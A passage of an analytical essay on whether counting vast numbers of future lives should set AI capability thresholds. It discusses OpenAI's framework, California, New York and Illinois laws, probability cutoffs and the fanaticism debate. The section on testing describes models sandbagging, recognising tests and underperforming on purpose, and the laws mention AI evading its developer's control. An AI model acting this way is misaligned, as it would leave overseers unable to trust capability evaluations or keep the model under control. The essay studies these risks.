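# Objections to Letting the Size of the Future Set AI Capability Thresholds: Fanaticism, Pascal's Mugging and Political Legitimacy

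## What is an AI capability threshold, and which harms do present ones count?

An AI capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous AI ability at which a developer must add safeguards, restrict a model or stop work on it. The ability might be coaching an amateur through making a known pathogen, or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. Leading AI companies began to publish such thresholds in 2023, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring the largest developers to have them. Setting a threshold in advance is attractive because people decide what would be too dangerous before they have a finished model and money at stake in its release.

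Where a threshold should be set depends partly on how much harm a mistake could do. Human extinction would kill the eight billion people now alive and prevent every life that might have followed, perhaps trillions or far more. Someone who counts all those lives and multiplies stakes by probabilities can conclude that even a minute chance of danger is reason enough to restrict a model. Critics object that this reasoning is fanatical, because it lets tiny chances of vast outcomes override everything else. They add that it leaves people open to "Pascal's mugging", in which someone gets them to make a real sacrifice by making an unsupported claim about enormous stakes. Critics also object on political grounds that a government acting on such reasoning imposes contested values on citizens who may reasonably reject them.

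The debate borrows many of its terms from philosophy and decision theory. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as a global tyranny that never ends. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in decisions today, and its strong form holds that they matter most. Longtermism is about how much extinction would matter, so a longtermist need not think it likely.

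Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model, once released, has a one in a hundred chance of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 5,000 people, and otherwise kills nobody. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 5,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 50. This is an average over many imagined releases of the same kind, not a forecast that exactly 50 people will die. We can use it to compare harms with benefits. If the same release would certainly save 30 lives through better medicine, the expected deaths would outweigh the lives saved.

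### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of AI ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It defines two levels in each area, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives "novices", people with only basic technical training, meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give them. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can, once connected to laboratory equipment, engineer a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish by itself.

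A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and in the 2025 text the company committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. In *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity. It judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

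OpenAI first uses automated tests to check whether a model has reached a level, and it decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has. The biology tests cover the process of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include questions on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. If more evidence seems necessary, the company turns to slower studies, such as having experts try to get dangerous help from the model or running trials in a real laboratory. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker might get around refusals. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders then reviews the results and recommends what to do, and the company's top management makes the final decision.

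All of this provides evidence about a model's ability but never certainty, so the people interpreting it may treat a dangerous model as safe (a false negative) or a safe model as dangerous (a false positive). A false negative can lead to an attack that the model made possible, while a false positive deprives people of a useful product and costs the developer money.

Tests can fail to detect a model's dangerous abilities. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet after release, and that users of leading models have kept discovering unsuspected abilities for months. A clever enough model might also recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Häggström concludes that the whole procedure is largely circular, because the tests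 are only useful if the model is not deceiving the testers. That seems too strong for tests of what a model can help a human attacker do, where a high score is still informative even if a low one is not. But a low score should reassure us less than it appears to. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, since it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do and lists sandbagging among the problems it is still researching.

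False positives also have drawbacks, as do restrictions that turn out to be justified. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, after Astra came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity.

Because the evidence is uncertain, a written capability level does not settle what to do. A decision-maker also needs a probability cutoff, which is how likely it must be that a model is dangerous before they treat it as past the threshold. Suppose that after all the tests, OpenAI's reviewers think it 10% likely that a model has reached High in biology. Under the same written rule, a reviewer with a cutoff of 50% would release it without special safeguards, while a reviewer with a cutoff of 5% would not.

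OpenAI puts no number on this cutoff. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company may release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so somebody must also judge how much remaining risk is acceptable. It makes sense to lower the cutoff as false negatives get worse relative to false positives. Counting trillions of future lives could therefore lower it, because they make a false negative almost immeasurably worse than a false positive.

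### The harms that current rules count

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the model for the American state laws. Its text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents. The statute applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These figures determine who must comply, but the statute leaves developers to specify which abilities are dangerous. Each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a "catastrophic risk".

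SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures "more than 50 people" or does over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Loss of control therefore counts only if it threatens harm on that scale. The definition does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as "foreseeable and material".

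New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, uses the same thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars and covers the same kinds of incident. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's notice *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026. The definition in the engrossed bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also matches California's. The enacted version closely tracks the other two states' definitions, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Illinois's main addition is a compulsory outside audit.

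OpenAI sets its bar higher. By "severe harm" the company means "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It explains the high bar as a way of giving the worst risks attention in keeping with their size. For the Critical level in biology it mentions the possibility of millions of deaths, and for Critical self-improvement it mentions the risk that people could fail to keep control of the AI system itself. Side by side, the state laws and OpenAI's framework look like this:

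| Text | Deaths and injuries | Money | Loss of control | Stated probability | Future generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from AGORA | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in property damage in one incident | Yes, if it threatens harm on that scale | None; the risk must be "foreseeable and material" | No mention in the definition |
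| New York's RAISE Act amendment, from New York State Senate | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | No mention in the definition |
| Illinois's SB 315 as engrossed, from Illinois General Assembly | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | No mention in the definition |
| *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, from OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Yes, as a risk of AI self-improvement | None; there must be a plausible causal pathway to the harm | No mention in the definition |

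European law is less specific about how much harm counts. In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" includes negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, singles out weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. American and European wording may be converging in company documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, includes in systemic risk "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", a phrase very close to California's.

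The other two large developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, take a similar approach. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its example of a catastrophe. OpenAI acknowledges that, like Anthropic, it writes paired reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. It says its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity and includes an explicit decision about whether each risk is acceptable.

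Each of the four harm definitions in the table sets a minimum level of harm, and none depends on the number of future lives. Extinction would meet all four, but an incident that killed 51 people would also meet the definitions in the state laws, which give extinction no extra weight. A legislator who had never heard of longtermism, or who thought it absurd, could vote for all three statutes.

OpenAI's framework is, if anything, further from reasoning about astronomical numbers of future lives than its high bar suggests. The company tracks a capability as a source of severe harm only if it can identify a causal pathway to that harm and build tests that closely follow the risk. A stranger's bare assertion that some model might destroy a trillion lives would meet neither condition. The harm must also be one that nobody could cause on that scale with existing tools, and it must be either immediate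 or irreparable. This last criterion comes closest to the idea of an existential catastrophe, but it concerns whether anyone could still repair the damage, not how many descendants the victims would have had.

The objections to astronomical reasoning are therefore aimed at an argument about where thresholds and cutoffs ought to lie, not at SB 53 or the *Preparedness Framework* as they stand. That argument can still influence the people who set them, because the rules leave much room for judgment about when a risk is "material" or when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. California's and New York's legislators also wrote, in their laws' opening findings, that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

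How one measures that scale matters a great deal. If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing human extinction, the expected loss is 8 lives when counting only the eight billion people now alive. That is less than the loss from an incident certain to kill 51 people. Including 10^16 future lives, a figure that appears often in this literature, raises the expected loss to ten million lives, almost 200,000 times the loss from the certain incident. A developer who took proportionality to mean expected value, and who counted future people, would have to direct nearly all of its caution at the remote possibility. The statutory definitions neither require nor rule out that reading.

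Where to set the most consequential thresholds is still an open question. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that AI companies would agree on the limits together, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but do not say where to set it. The reasons they give are human control, individual agency and freedom, so they too argue without counting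 future lives. But they leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and people will surely bring up the stakes in that discussion.

### Numerical limits on the risk of extinction

A few people have said how much extinction risk they would accept. Häggström recounts that in 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would tolerate in exchange for continued AI development, and gave his own as 2%.

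With eight billion people alive, a two per cent risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, which sounds monstrous. Aaronson's defence is that humanity faces many other threats even if nobody builds advanced AI, and that AI might rescue us from them. Future generations play no explicit part in this defence as Häggström reports it. If humanity could go extinct with or without AI, the same future is at stake either way, so its size cancels out and the comparison depends only on which path carries the lower risk. The size of the future matters only when someone weighs extinction against benefits of another sort, such as cheaper goods or earlier cures.

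Häggström explains a practical difficulty with using such a number to judge individual models. If 2% is acceptable for one release, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for each release by every rival company. The risks accumulate, so with an independent 2% risk each time, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98^n, which falls below one half at the 35th. A 2% limit on the total risk from all releases therefore requires a far lower limit for each model.

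Häggström declines to name a personal limit but puts bounds on it. It is far above 10^-30, a probability so small that crossing a street probably carries a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe, and far below the present risk, which Häggström judged in August 2025 to be well into double-digit percentages. Others will dispute that estimate. Häggström replies that AI developers should have to demonstrate, before release, that the risk is small.

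Between those bounds, Häggström considers a probability of one in a million. A model with that probability of killing everyone alive kills 8,000 people in expectation, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Counting 10^16 future lives instead of the present population raises the expected toll to ten billion. Häggström takes that estimate of future lives from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and describes it as resting on conservative assumptions. Bostrom also has larger estimates, for futures in which people settle other galaxies or live as software. With some of those, even a probability of 10^-30 gives an expected toll in the trillions, and taking the arithmetic literally would rule out even crossing a street.

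Häggström is also unwilling to declare the risk forbidden on the basis of the smaller calculation alone. Häggström thinks the 8,000 expected deaths deserve "very serious weight", but decision theorists still disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large consequences. Häggström thinks longtermism has a lot going for it, but has come to see it as "an impractical detour" in arguing for action against extinction by AI. If AI may kill everyone now living by 2030, Häggström sees no need to argue about people a million years from now.

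## How can the number of future lives move a threshold?

Häggström can leave distant generations out of his argument because the risk he sees is large and near. But when a model is almost certainly harmless, whether to restrict it can depend on the number of future lives, as a short calculation shows. The calculation and all the other cutoffs below are original illustrations with invented inputs, not published rules.

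### Deriving the cutoff

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Let C be the cost of a false positive and L the loss from a false negative. Restriction may not remove the whole danger, since thieves might steal the model or a rival might release a similar one, so let r be the share of the risk that it does remove. If the model is dangerous, restricting it saves r × L. If the model is safe, restricting it wastes C. Someone who maximises expected value will therefore restrict when

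p × r × L > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C + rL) > C, so the probability cutoff is

p* = C / (C + rL)

Suppose that C is 1,000 lives, because a safe model would have saved that many patients during the delay, and that restriction removes all of the risk, so r = 1. The cutoff then depends only on what a false negative would cost:

| What a false negative destroys | L, in lives | Cutoff p* |
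|---|---|---|
| The victims of one large attack | 5,000 | 17% |
| Everyone now alive | 8 × 10^9 | 1.25 × 10^-7, or one in eight million |
| A long future on Earth | 10^16 | 10^-13, or one in ten trillion |
| A future of digital minds among the stars | 10^52 | 10^-49 |

Once L is much larger than C, multiplying L by ten divides the cutoff by ten. Raising L from the present population to 10^16 lives makes the cutoff more than a million times stricter, even though the model and the evidence are the same.

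The last three rows assume that a dangerous model would certainly end humanity. If it had only a 1% chance of doing so, L would be a hundred times smaller and those cutoffs about a hundred times higher. Raising a cutoff from 10^-49 to 10^-47 would barely help a developer.

A model could get below a cutoff of 10^-13 by passing enough independent tests. Suppose reviewers start out thinking it 1% likely that a model is dangerous, and they have a test that every safe model passes but a dangerous model passes only once in a hundred tries. A pass lowers the probability of danger to about one in 10,000. Passing three independent tests of this quality would clear the model if we count only people now alive, and passing six would clear it if we count 10^16 future lives.

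But the tests are not independent if a model is sandbagging. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the model is dangerous and able to hide it on every test. Then no number of clean results can bring p below about one in a billion, which is 10,000 times the cutoff. The developer would have to restrict models that had shown no sign of the dangerous ability, even if the written description of that ability had not changed.

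### Where the large numbers come from

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reconstructs the calculation behind Bostrom's 10^16 lives. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. The calculation leaves out space settlement and minds that run as software.

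The philosopher William MacAskill assumes ten billion people for 500 million years and arrives at 5 × 10^16 future lives. He and Hilary Greaves have also estimated 10^14 lives if humanity stays on Earth for a million years, 10^27 if it settles the solar system, and 10^36 if it settles the Milky Way. All these estimates multiply the number of people a region could support by how long it could support them.

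Whether people in the far future should count as much as we do is a moral question. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley write in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. If they are right, the totals can go into L without being discounted for distance in time.

Bostrom concluded from his figure of 10^16 future lives that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. The arithmetic is correct because one millionth of a percentage point is 10^-8, and 10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives.

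*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) quotes a passage in which Bostrom supposes that an interstellar civilisation could support at least 10^52 lives in digital form. Bostrom gives that estimate a 1% chance of being right and then considers reducing risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. He values the reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10^20. But 1% of 10^52 is 10^50, and multiplying that by the reduction of 10^-20 gives 10^30, so Bostrom's figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't weaken his argument, since either number would far exceed anything weighed against it, but it shows that intuition is not much use for checking sums of this size.

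A reduction in risk like Bostrom's is a difference-making probability, the probability that an act changes whether the catastrophe happens. In the cutoff formula, this probability is p × r. Tarsney points out that it can be tiny even when the catastrophe is fairly likely. For example, a reviewer might think that AI will quite probably cause extinction this century but that restricting this particular model is very unlikely to prevent it.

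### When restriction can also cost the future

So far, the only harm counted from restricting a safe model has been the loss of 1,000 lives. Restricting it might also put the long-term future at risk. A careful developer that holds back may lose its lead to a careless one, or humanity may have to wait longer for tools that would protect it from other threats.

Delay alone does little harm on this way of counting. Bostrom argued in 2003 that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last for years or decades, so lowering the risk of extinction matters far more than settling space sooner. Delay does much more harm when it leaves people exposed for longer to another threat of extinction.

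Let q be the probability that restricting a safe model costs humanity its long-term future. A false positive now costs C + qL instead of C, and the cutoff becomes

p* = (C + qL) / (C + qL + rL)

L now appears above and below the line. As it grows, C stops mattering and the cutoff approaches

q / (q + r)

The size of the future has cancelled out. Suppose that q is one in a million and that restriction removes a tenth of the risk, so r = 0.1. The limit is 0.000001 / 0.100001, or almost exactly one in 100,000. With C still at 1,000 lives, the cutoffs are:

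| Lives at stake | Cutoff if q = 0 | Cutoff if q = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^9 | 1.25 × 10^-6 | 1.1 × 10^-5 |
| 10^16 | 10^-12 | 1.0 × 10^-5 |
| 10^52 | 10^-48 | 1.0 × 10^-5 |

In the middle column the cutoff falls by 42 orders of magnitude from top to bottom. In the right-hand column it falls by about a tenth, and nearly all of that happens before L reaches 10^16 lives. The size of the future stops mattering to the cutoff once L is well above C/q, which is a billion lives here, and the present population is already past that point.

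Modest assumptions can give q a value of one in a million. Restricting a safe model might have a 1% chance of giving a less careful developer the lead, and that developer's lead might raise the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. Or perhaps other threats carry a one in 10,000 risk of extinction per century, which safe AI would have ended. A year's delay would then add about one in a million to the risk of extinction. These are guesses, and someone else might put q at one in a billion, which would lower the limit to one in 100 million. But a reviewer who restricts a model over a one-in-a-trillion chance that it is dangerous cannot consistently dismiss q as too speculative to count.

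Developers still could not release whatever they liked, because a cutoff of one in 100,000 is 5,000 times stricter than the 5% used earlier by the more cautious of OpenAI's imagined reviewers. But when the same future is at stake on both sides, its size drops out of the calculation, as it did for the same reason in Aaronson's defence of a 2% limit. The reviewer has to ask instead how likely a rival is to catch up, how careful that rival would be, and how much restriction reduces the danger. If restriction mostly lets someone else release an equally dangerous model, r may be no larger than q, and then the cutoff is at least 50%.

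The number of future lives therefore has its full effect only when q is zero or extremely small.

### Does surviving this century secure the future?

Even with q at zero, an L of 10^16 assumes that humanity, if it survives this model, will last its full billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that it probably would not, because other dangers would follow. He uses expected value and accepts that future people count, so a longtermist cannot dismiss his argument as resting on different moral assumptions.

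Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from a model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction. Suppose the risk is 20% per century, close to several estimates of the risk we face in this one. Humanity then has a 0.8 chance of surviving this century, a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance of surviving the next as well, then 0.512, and so on. These chances add up to 4, so on average we have four centuries ahead of us. In general, if the risk per century is x, the future is worth v × (1 − x)/x. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999 centuries, far more than four but far fewer than Bostrom's ten million.

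Thorstad recalculates MacAskill's estimate of 5 × 10^16 future lives with a continuing risk of 20% and gets about 4 × 10^10. Adding the eight billion people alive today gives an L of 4.8 × 10^10 and, with C = 1,000 and r = 1, a cutoff of about 2 × 10^-8. This is six times stricter than the cutoff for present people alone. With MacAskill's original figure, it would be millions of times stricter.

In this model, halving this century's extinction risk is worth the same whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. At 20% we remove ten times as much risk, but the future we save is only a tenth as long, so the two effects cancel. Pessimism about extinction therefore does not make prevention more valuable, and if we compare equal absolute cuts, such as a tenth of a percentage point, it makes prevention less valuable. Whatever the starting risk, the gain from lowering it in this century alone can never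 exceed the value of one extra century.

One extra century is still worth having. At ten billion lives per century, cutting a 20% risk to 19.9% saves 50 million lives in expectation. Thorstad disputes the claim that the value is astronomical, meaning so large that it settles every comparison in advance.

Assuming that the future gets better over time raises the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. In *High risk, low reward*, if the risk stays at 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5 times the value of the present century when value grows linearly, and 4.5 times when it grows with the square of time. The figure for squared growth reaches millions only when the risk falls to 0.02% per century.

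Bostrom's one millionth of one percentage point is worth 10^8 lives only if it is an increase in the chance that humanity survives all ten million centuries. Thorstad calculates that to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long at a constant risk, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. That is around 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. The apparently tiny change therefore requires a huge reduction in risk, most of it in centuries that we have little power over.

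These corrections can reverse a policy comparison. Thorstad starts from a published estimate that, on the most favourable inputs, a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes would save a year of life for about 13 cents. If the background risk is 20% per century and the programme affects risk in this century only, it costs $250 per year of life, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health programmes. Other inputs, particularly a lower background risk, would make the programme more cost-effective than the benchmark again, but the case for it now depends on which inputs are chosen.

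### How many people will there be?

A long future might also contain fewer people than its length suggests. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) project fewer than 30 billion further births in total if the whole world settled at the United States' 2020 fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman. A population needs slightly more than two to replace itself. About 120 billion people have been born so far, so about four-fifths of all human births would already have happened. By 2350 there would be 20 million births a year, compared with around 140 million in 2022.

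The exact birth rate matters little. At 1.8 children per woman, the rate in South America, roughly 30 billion more people would be born, and at South Korea's 1.0, roughly 20 billion. MacAskill's total is more than a million times higher because he asked how many people could live if humanity kept ten billion on Earth for 500 million years, while Geruso and Spears ask how many will be born if people go on having families of the size that is now normal. Food and land once held populations down, so what a region could support was a fair guide to how many people would live there. It is a worse guide now that people in richer countries tend to have fewer children.

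With 30 billion future births and eight billion people alive now, L is 3.8 × 10^10 and the cutoff is about 2.6 × 10^-8, which is close to the result for a continuing 20% risk.

Geruso and Spears would not want anyone to treat this as a forecast. They think it silly to follow the curve down to the last couple, and they cite an estimate of a 90% chance that global fertility stays below replacement until 2300, which leaves a 10% chance that it recovers before then. In *depopulation and longtermism*, a later summary of the chapter, one of them repeats that depopulation is "a risk, not a certainty". They want to persuade longtermists to study depopulation as a threat to the long-term future, because a small population could be easier to wipe out.

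That 10% chance of recovery greatly raises the expected number of lives. Suppose that a recovery in fertility would lead to Bostrom's 10^16 lives and that continued decline would lead to 30 billion. The expected number is then about 10^15, so being 90% sure of decline raises the cutoff only tenfold, from 10^-13 to 10^-12. The projections also cover only human births, not the digital minds that account for all of the 10^52 lives.

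### A small chance of lasting safety

Longtermists can answer the argument from continuing risk in the same way. Perhaps we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", when our technology is powerful enough to destroy us and we have not yet learned to manage it. If we survive this period, the risk may fall very low and stay there.

Suppose the perilous time lasts two centuries, with a 20% risk in each, and the risk afterwards is 0.1% per century. We then have a 64% chance of getting through, after which we can expect about 1,000 more centuries, so the future is worth roughly 640 centuries instead of four. At ten billion lives per century, the cutoff falls to about 1.6 × 10^-10. But if the peril lasts fifty centuries, the chance of getting through is about one in 70,000, and the future is again worth four centuries. *High risk, low reward* compares this to a person with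 a 20% daily chance of dying. It makes sense for that person to devote almost everything to surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but they would do better to enjoy the time left if it lasts a year.

Thorstad doubts that humanity is in a short "time of perils" that will give way to very low risk. People who think the risk is high now usually blame powerful technology, and technology will presumably become more powerful. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser short on detail. He is more impressed by an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety, but it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the pessimists mainly fear new technology. He leaves aside the suggestion that AI might end the time of perils, saying it raises too many questions for one paper.

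That suggestion is central to the replies. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post in an online debate about Thorstad's work, distinguishes dangers that recur from dangers that we face only once. Nuclear war could happen in any century. The transition to superintelligence may happen only once, and a benign superintelligence might then keep the other risks permanently low. The post puts the chance that something will secure our long-term survival at 5 or 10%. When asked why the figure was not 0.5% or 50%, the post's author called it a subjective judgement.

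*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* applies the same idea with more pessimistic numbers. It assumes a 10% chance that humanity can ever reduce the risk to almost zero, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us first. Together these make prevention only a hundred times less valuable, so Bostrom's 10^16 lives become 10^14 in expectation, and the cutoff is 10^-11. The expected stakes would be ordinary in size only if the probability of a vast future fell as fast as its value rose, and the post finds no good reason to think that it does.

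Uncertainty about the numbers makes this reply stronger. Tarsney has pointed out that uncertainty spanning several orders of magnitude tends to raise the average. Suppose your best guess is 10^16 future lives, but you think 10^15 and 10^17 equally likely. The average of those two is about 5 × 10^16, five times your best guess. If the two figures are instead 10^11 and 10^21, the average is 50,000 times your best guess.

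The same thing happens with the rate of extinction. At a constant 0.1% a year, a figure economists have used, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is one in 22,000. If the true rate is just as likely to be 0.01%, the chance rises to about 18%, nearly all of it from the lower rate. A model with a single fixed rate leaves out the cases that contribute most to the average. This seems to me the weakest point in Thorstad's argument, at least for anyone who accepts expected value.

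Thorstad argues that his corrections to longtermist estimates add up. In *#18 David Thorstad*, he told the podcasters Pierson and Gibert that whenever he presents one, somebody objects that they can accept it and remain a longtermist. Allowing only a small chance that he is wrong about population might lower their estimate by eight orders of magnitude, and doing the same for the time of perils might lower it by nine more. A longtermist can accept either reduction alone, but together they turn 10^16 lives into a tenth of a life. The same reductions would still leave 10^35 of 10^52 lives, so the strategy works against Bostrom's conservative estimate but does little against his larger one.

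The two conceded possibilities may also be correlated. A world in which superintelligence has ended the risk of extinction is more likely than most to contain vast numbers of digital minds. If so, multiplying the two small probabilities as if they were independent would understate the chance of both.

People's prior beliefs about how plausible lasting safety is determine how many orders of magnitude each concession takes off the estimate, and there is little evidence to change those beliefs. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that "all of the disagreement is about priors". He finds it wild to suppose that risk will fall by many orders of magnitude and never rise again, while his opponents find it plausible, and both sides soon run out of arguments.

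The reply can work without tiny credences. If there is a 5% chance of lasting safety, with 10^16 lives to follow, the expected stakes are 5 × 10^14 lives, and 5% is not a remote possibility. Tiny probabilities enter when a reviewer uses those stakes to restrict a model that has, say, a one-in-a-trillion chance of being dangerous.

 That is what the formula requires if a false positive costs 100 lives, since the cutoff is then 2 × 10^-13.

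The larger estimates also depend on tiny credences about the stakes. If 10^52 future lives have a one in a billion billion chance of existing, they still add 10^34 to the expected total, which far outweighs everything learned from demography or the history of extinction. This can guide a decision only if a credence of 10^-18 is meaningful, yet nobody could say how it differs from 10^-22. The credence must also count in full proportion to the value attached to it. The fanaticism objection is directed at this proportional weighting, which a limit on utility would prevent.

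There is also no obvious place to stop. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* goes from 10^52 to futures with infinitely many happy minds. If L is infinite and q is zero, any probability above zero is past the cutoff. But a commenter on the post objects that every option then has infinite expected value, since each keeps some chance of the infinite outcome, so a decision-maker can no longer rank the options by expected value.

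Another commenter notes that the argument now has to assume more. It began with a dangerous technology that threatened a large future. It now needs a technology that is dangerous, could also remove every other danger if people used it well, and would be followed by an enormous population. If advanced AI is what would end the time of perils, then holding back a safe model could delay that end or leave it to someone less careful, so q is no longer zero. Suppose a reviewer gives lasting safety through AI a 5% chance and thinks that wrongly restricting one model has a one in 50,000 chance of forfeiting it. Then q is one in a million and, with r at 0.1, the cutoff is back at about one in 100,000, whether the future holds 10^16 lives or 10^52.

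## Why is it troubling to let tiny chances of vast outcomes decide, and why do some philosophers accept it?

A reviewer who counts 10^16 future lives, and who thinks that restriction cannot itself endanger the future, will restrict any model whose chance of being dangerous is above one in ten trillion. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being dangerous. Restricting it saves 10,000 lives in expectation, while 1,000 patients die whom a safe model would have saved, so the reviewer restricts it. If the reviewer restricts a million such models, a billion patients die, even though there was only about a one-in-a-million chance that any of the models was dangerous.

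Most people think it is a mistake to let a tiny chance of a vast outcome decide a choice. Philosophers call the view that it should decide "fanaticism", which in this debate is a technical term about risk and has nothing to do with zeal.

### What fanaticism says

Fanaticism has a positive and a negative form, which Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, defines roughly as follows:

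- **Positive fanaticism:** for any finite good x and any probability p above zero, there is some finite good y such that a chance p of getting y is better than getting x for sure.
- **Negative fanaticism:** for any finite loss x and any probability p above zero, there is some finite loss y such that suffering x for sure is better than running a risk p of suffering y.

Capability thresholds raise the negative form, because the reviewer accepts an almost certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a far greater one. Ordinary caution can look similar. Russell describes a woman with a slight cough who skips her mother's birthday party in case she has COVID-19 and infects her grandfather. She probably misses the party for nothing, but few people would call her unreasonable.

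In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) expects many people to find negative fanaticism less counterintuitive than positive fanaticism. Accepting a sure loss to avoid a tiny chance of disaster feels like buying insurance, while giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a better one feels like spending the rent on lottery tickets. But some of this difference comes from the wording. We can also describe the reviewer as sacrificing 1,000 patients to raise humanity's chance of a vast future by one in a trillion, which sounds much less prudent.

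Anyone who maximises expected value and sees no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be has to accept both forms. For example, a 10^-30 chance of losing more than 10^33 lives is worse in expectation than a sure loss of 1,000 lives, because 10^-30 times 10^33 is 1,000. If every life adds the same value however many others there are, then for any sure loss and any probability above zero, there is a possible loss large enough to be worse in expectation. Bounded utility, which puts a floor and a ceiling on how much any outcome can count, would block this argument.

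Fanaticism implies that some loss is so large that avoiding a one-in-a-trillion risk of it would justify 1,000 deaths. It leaves open how large that loss must be, so a fanatic could consistently think that 10^16 lives is too few.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, gives an example of the positive form. You can donate $2,000 either to a charity that would certainly prevent a death from malaria or to one that does speculative research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that your donation to the research would lead to vast numbers of people living blissful lives on such computers. Even if that chance is one in 10^100, the research has the higher expected value if enough lives are at stake.

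Wilkinson shares the intuition that it is wrong to let tiny chances of vast outcomes decide, but still defends fanaticism. Fanaticism is a much weaker claim than the rule that we should always maximise expected value, so Wilkinson can argue for it from premises that opponents of that rule might accept.

### A chain of small trades

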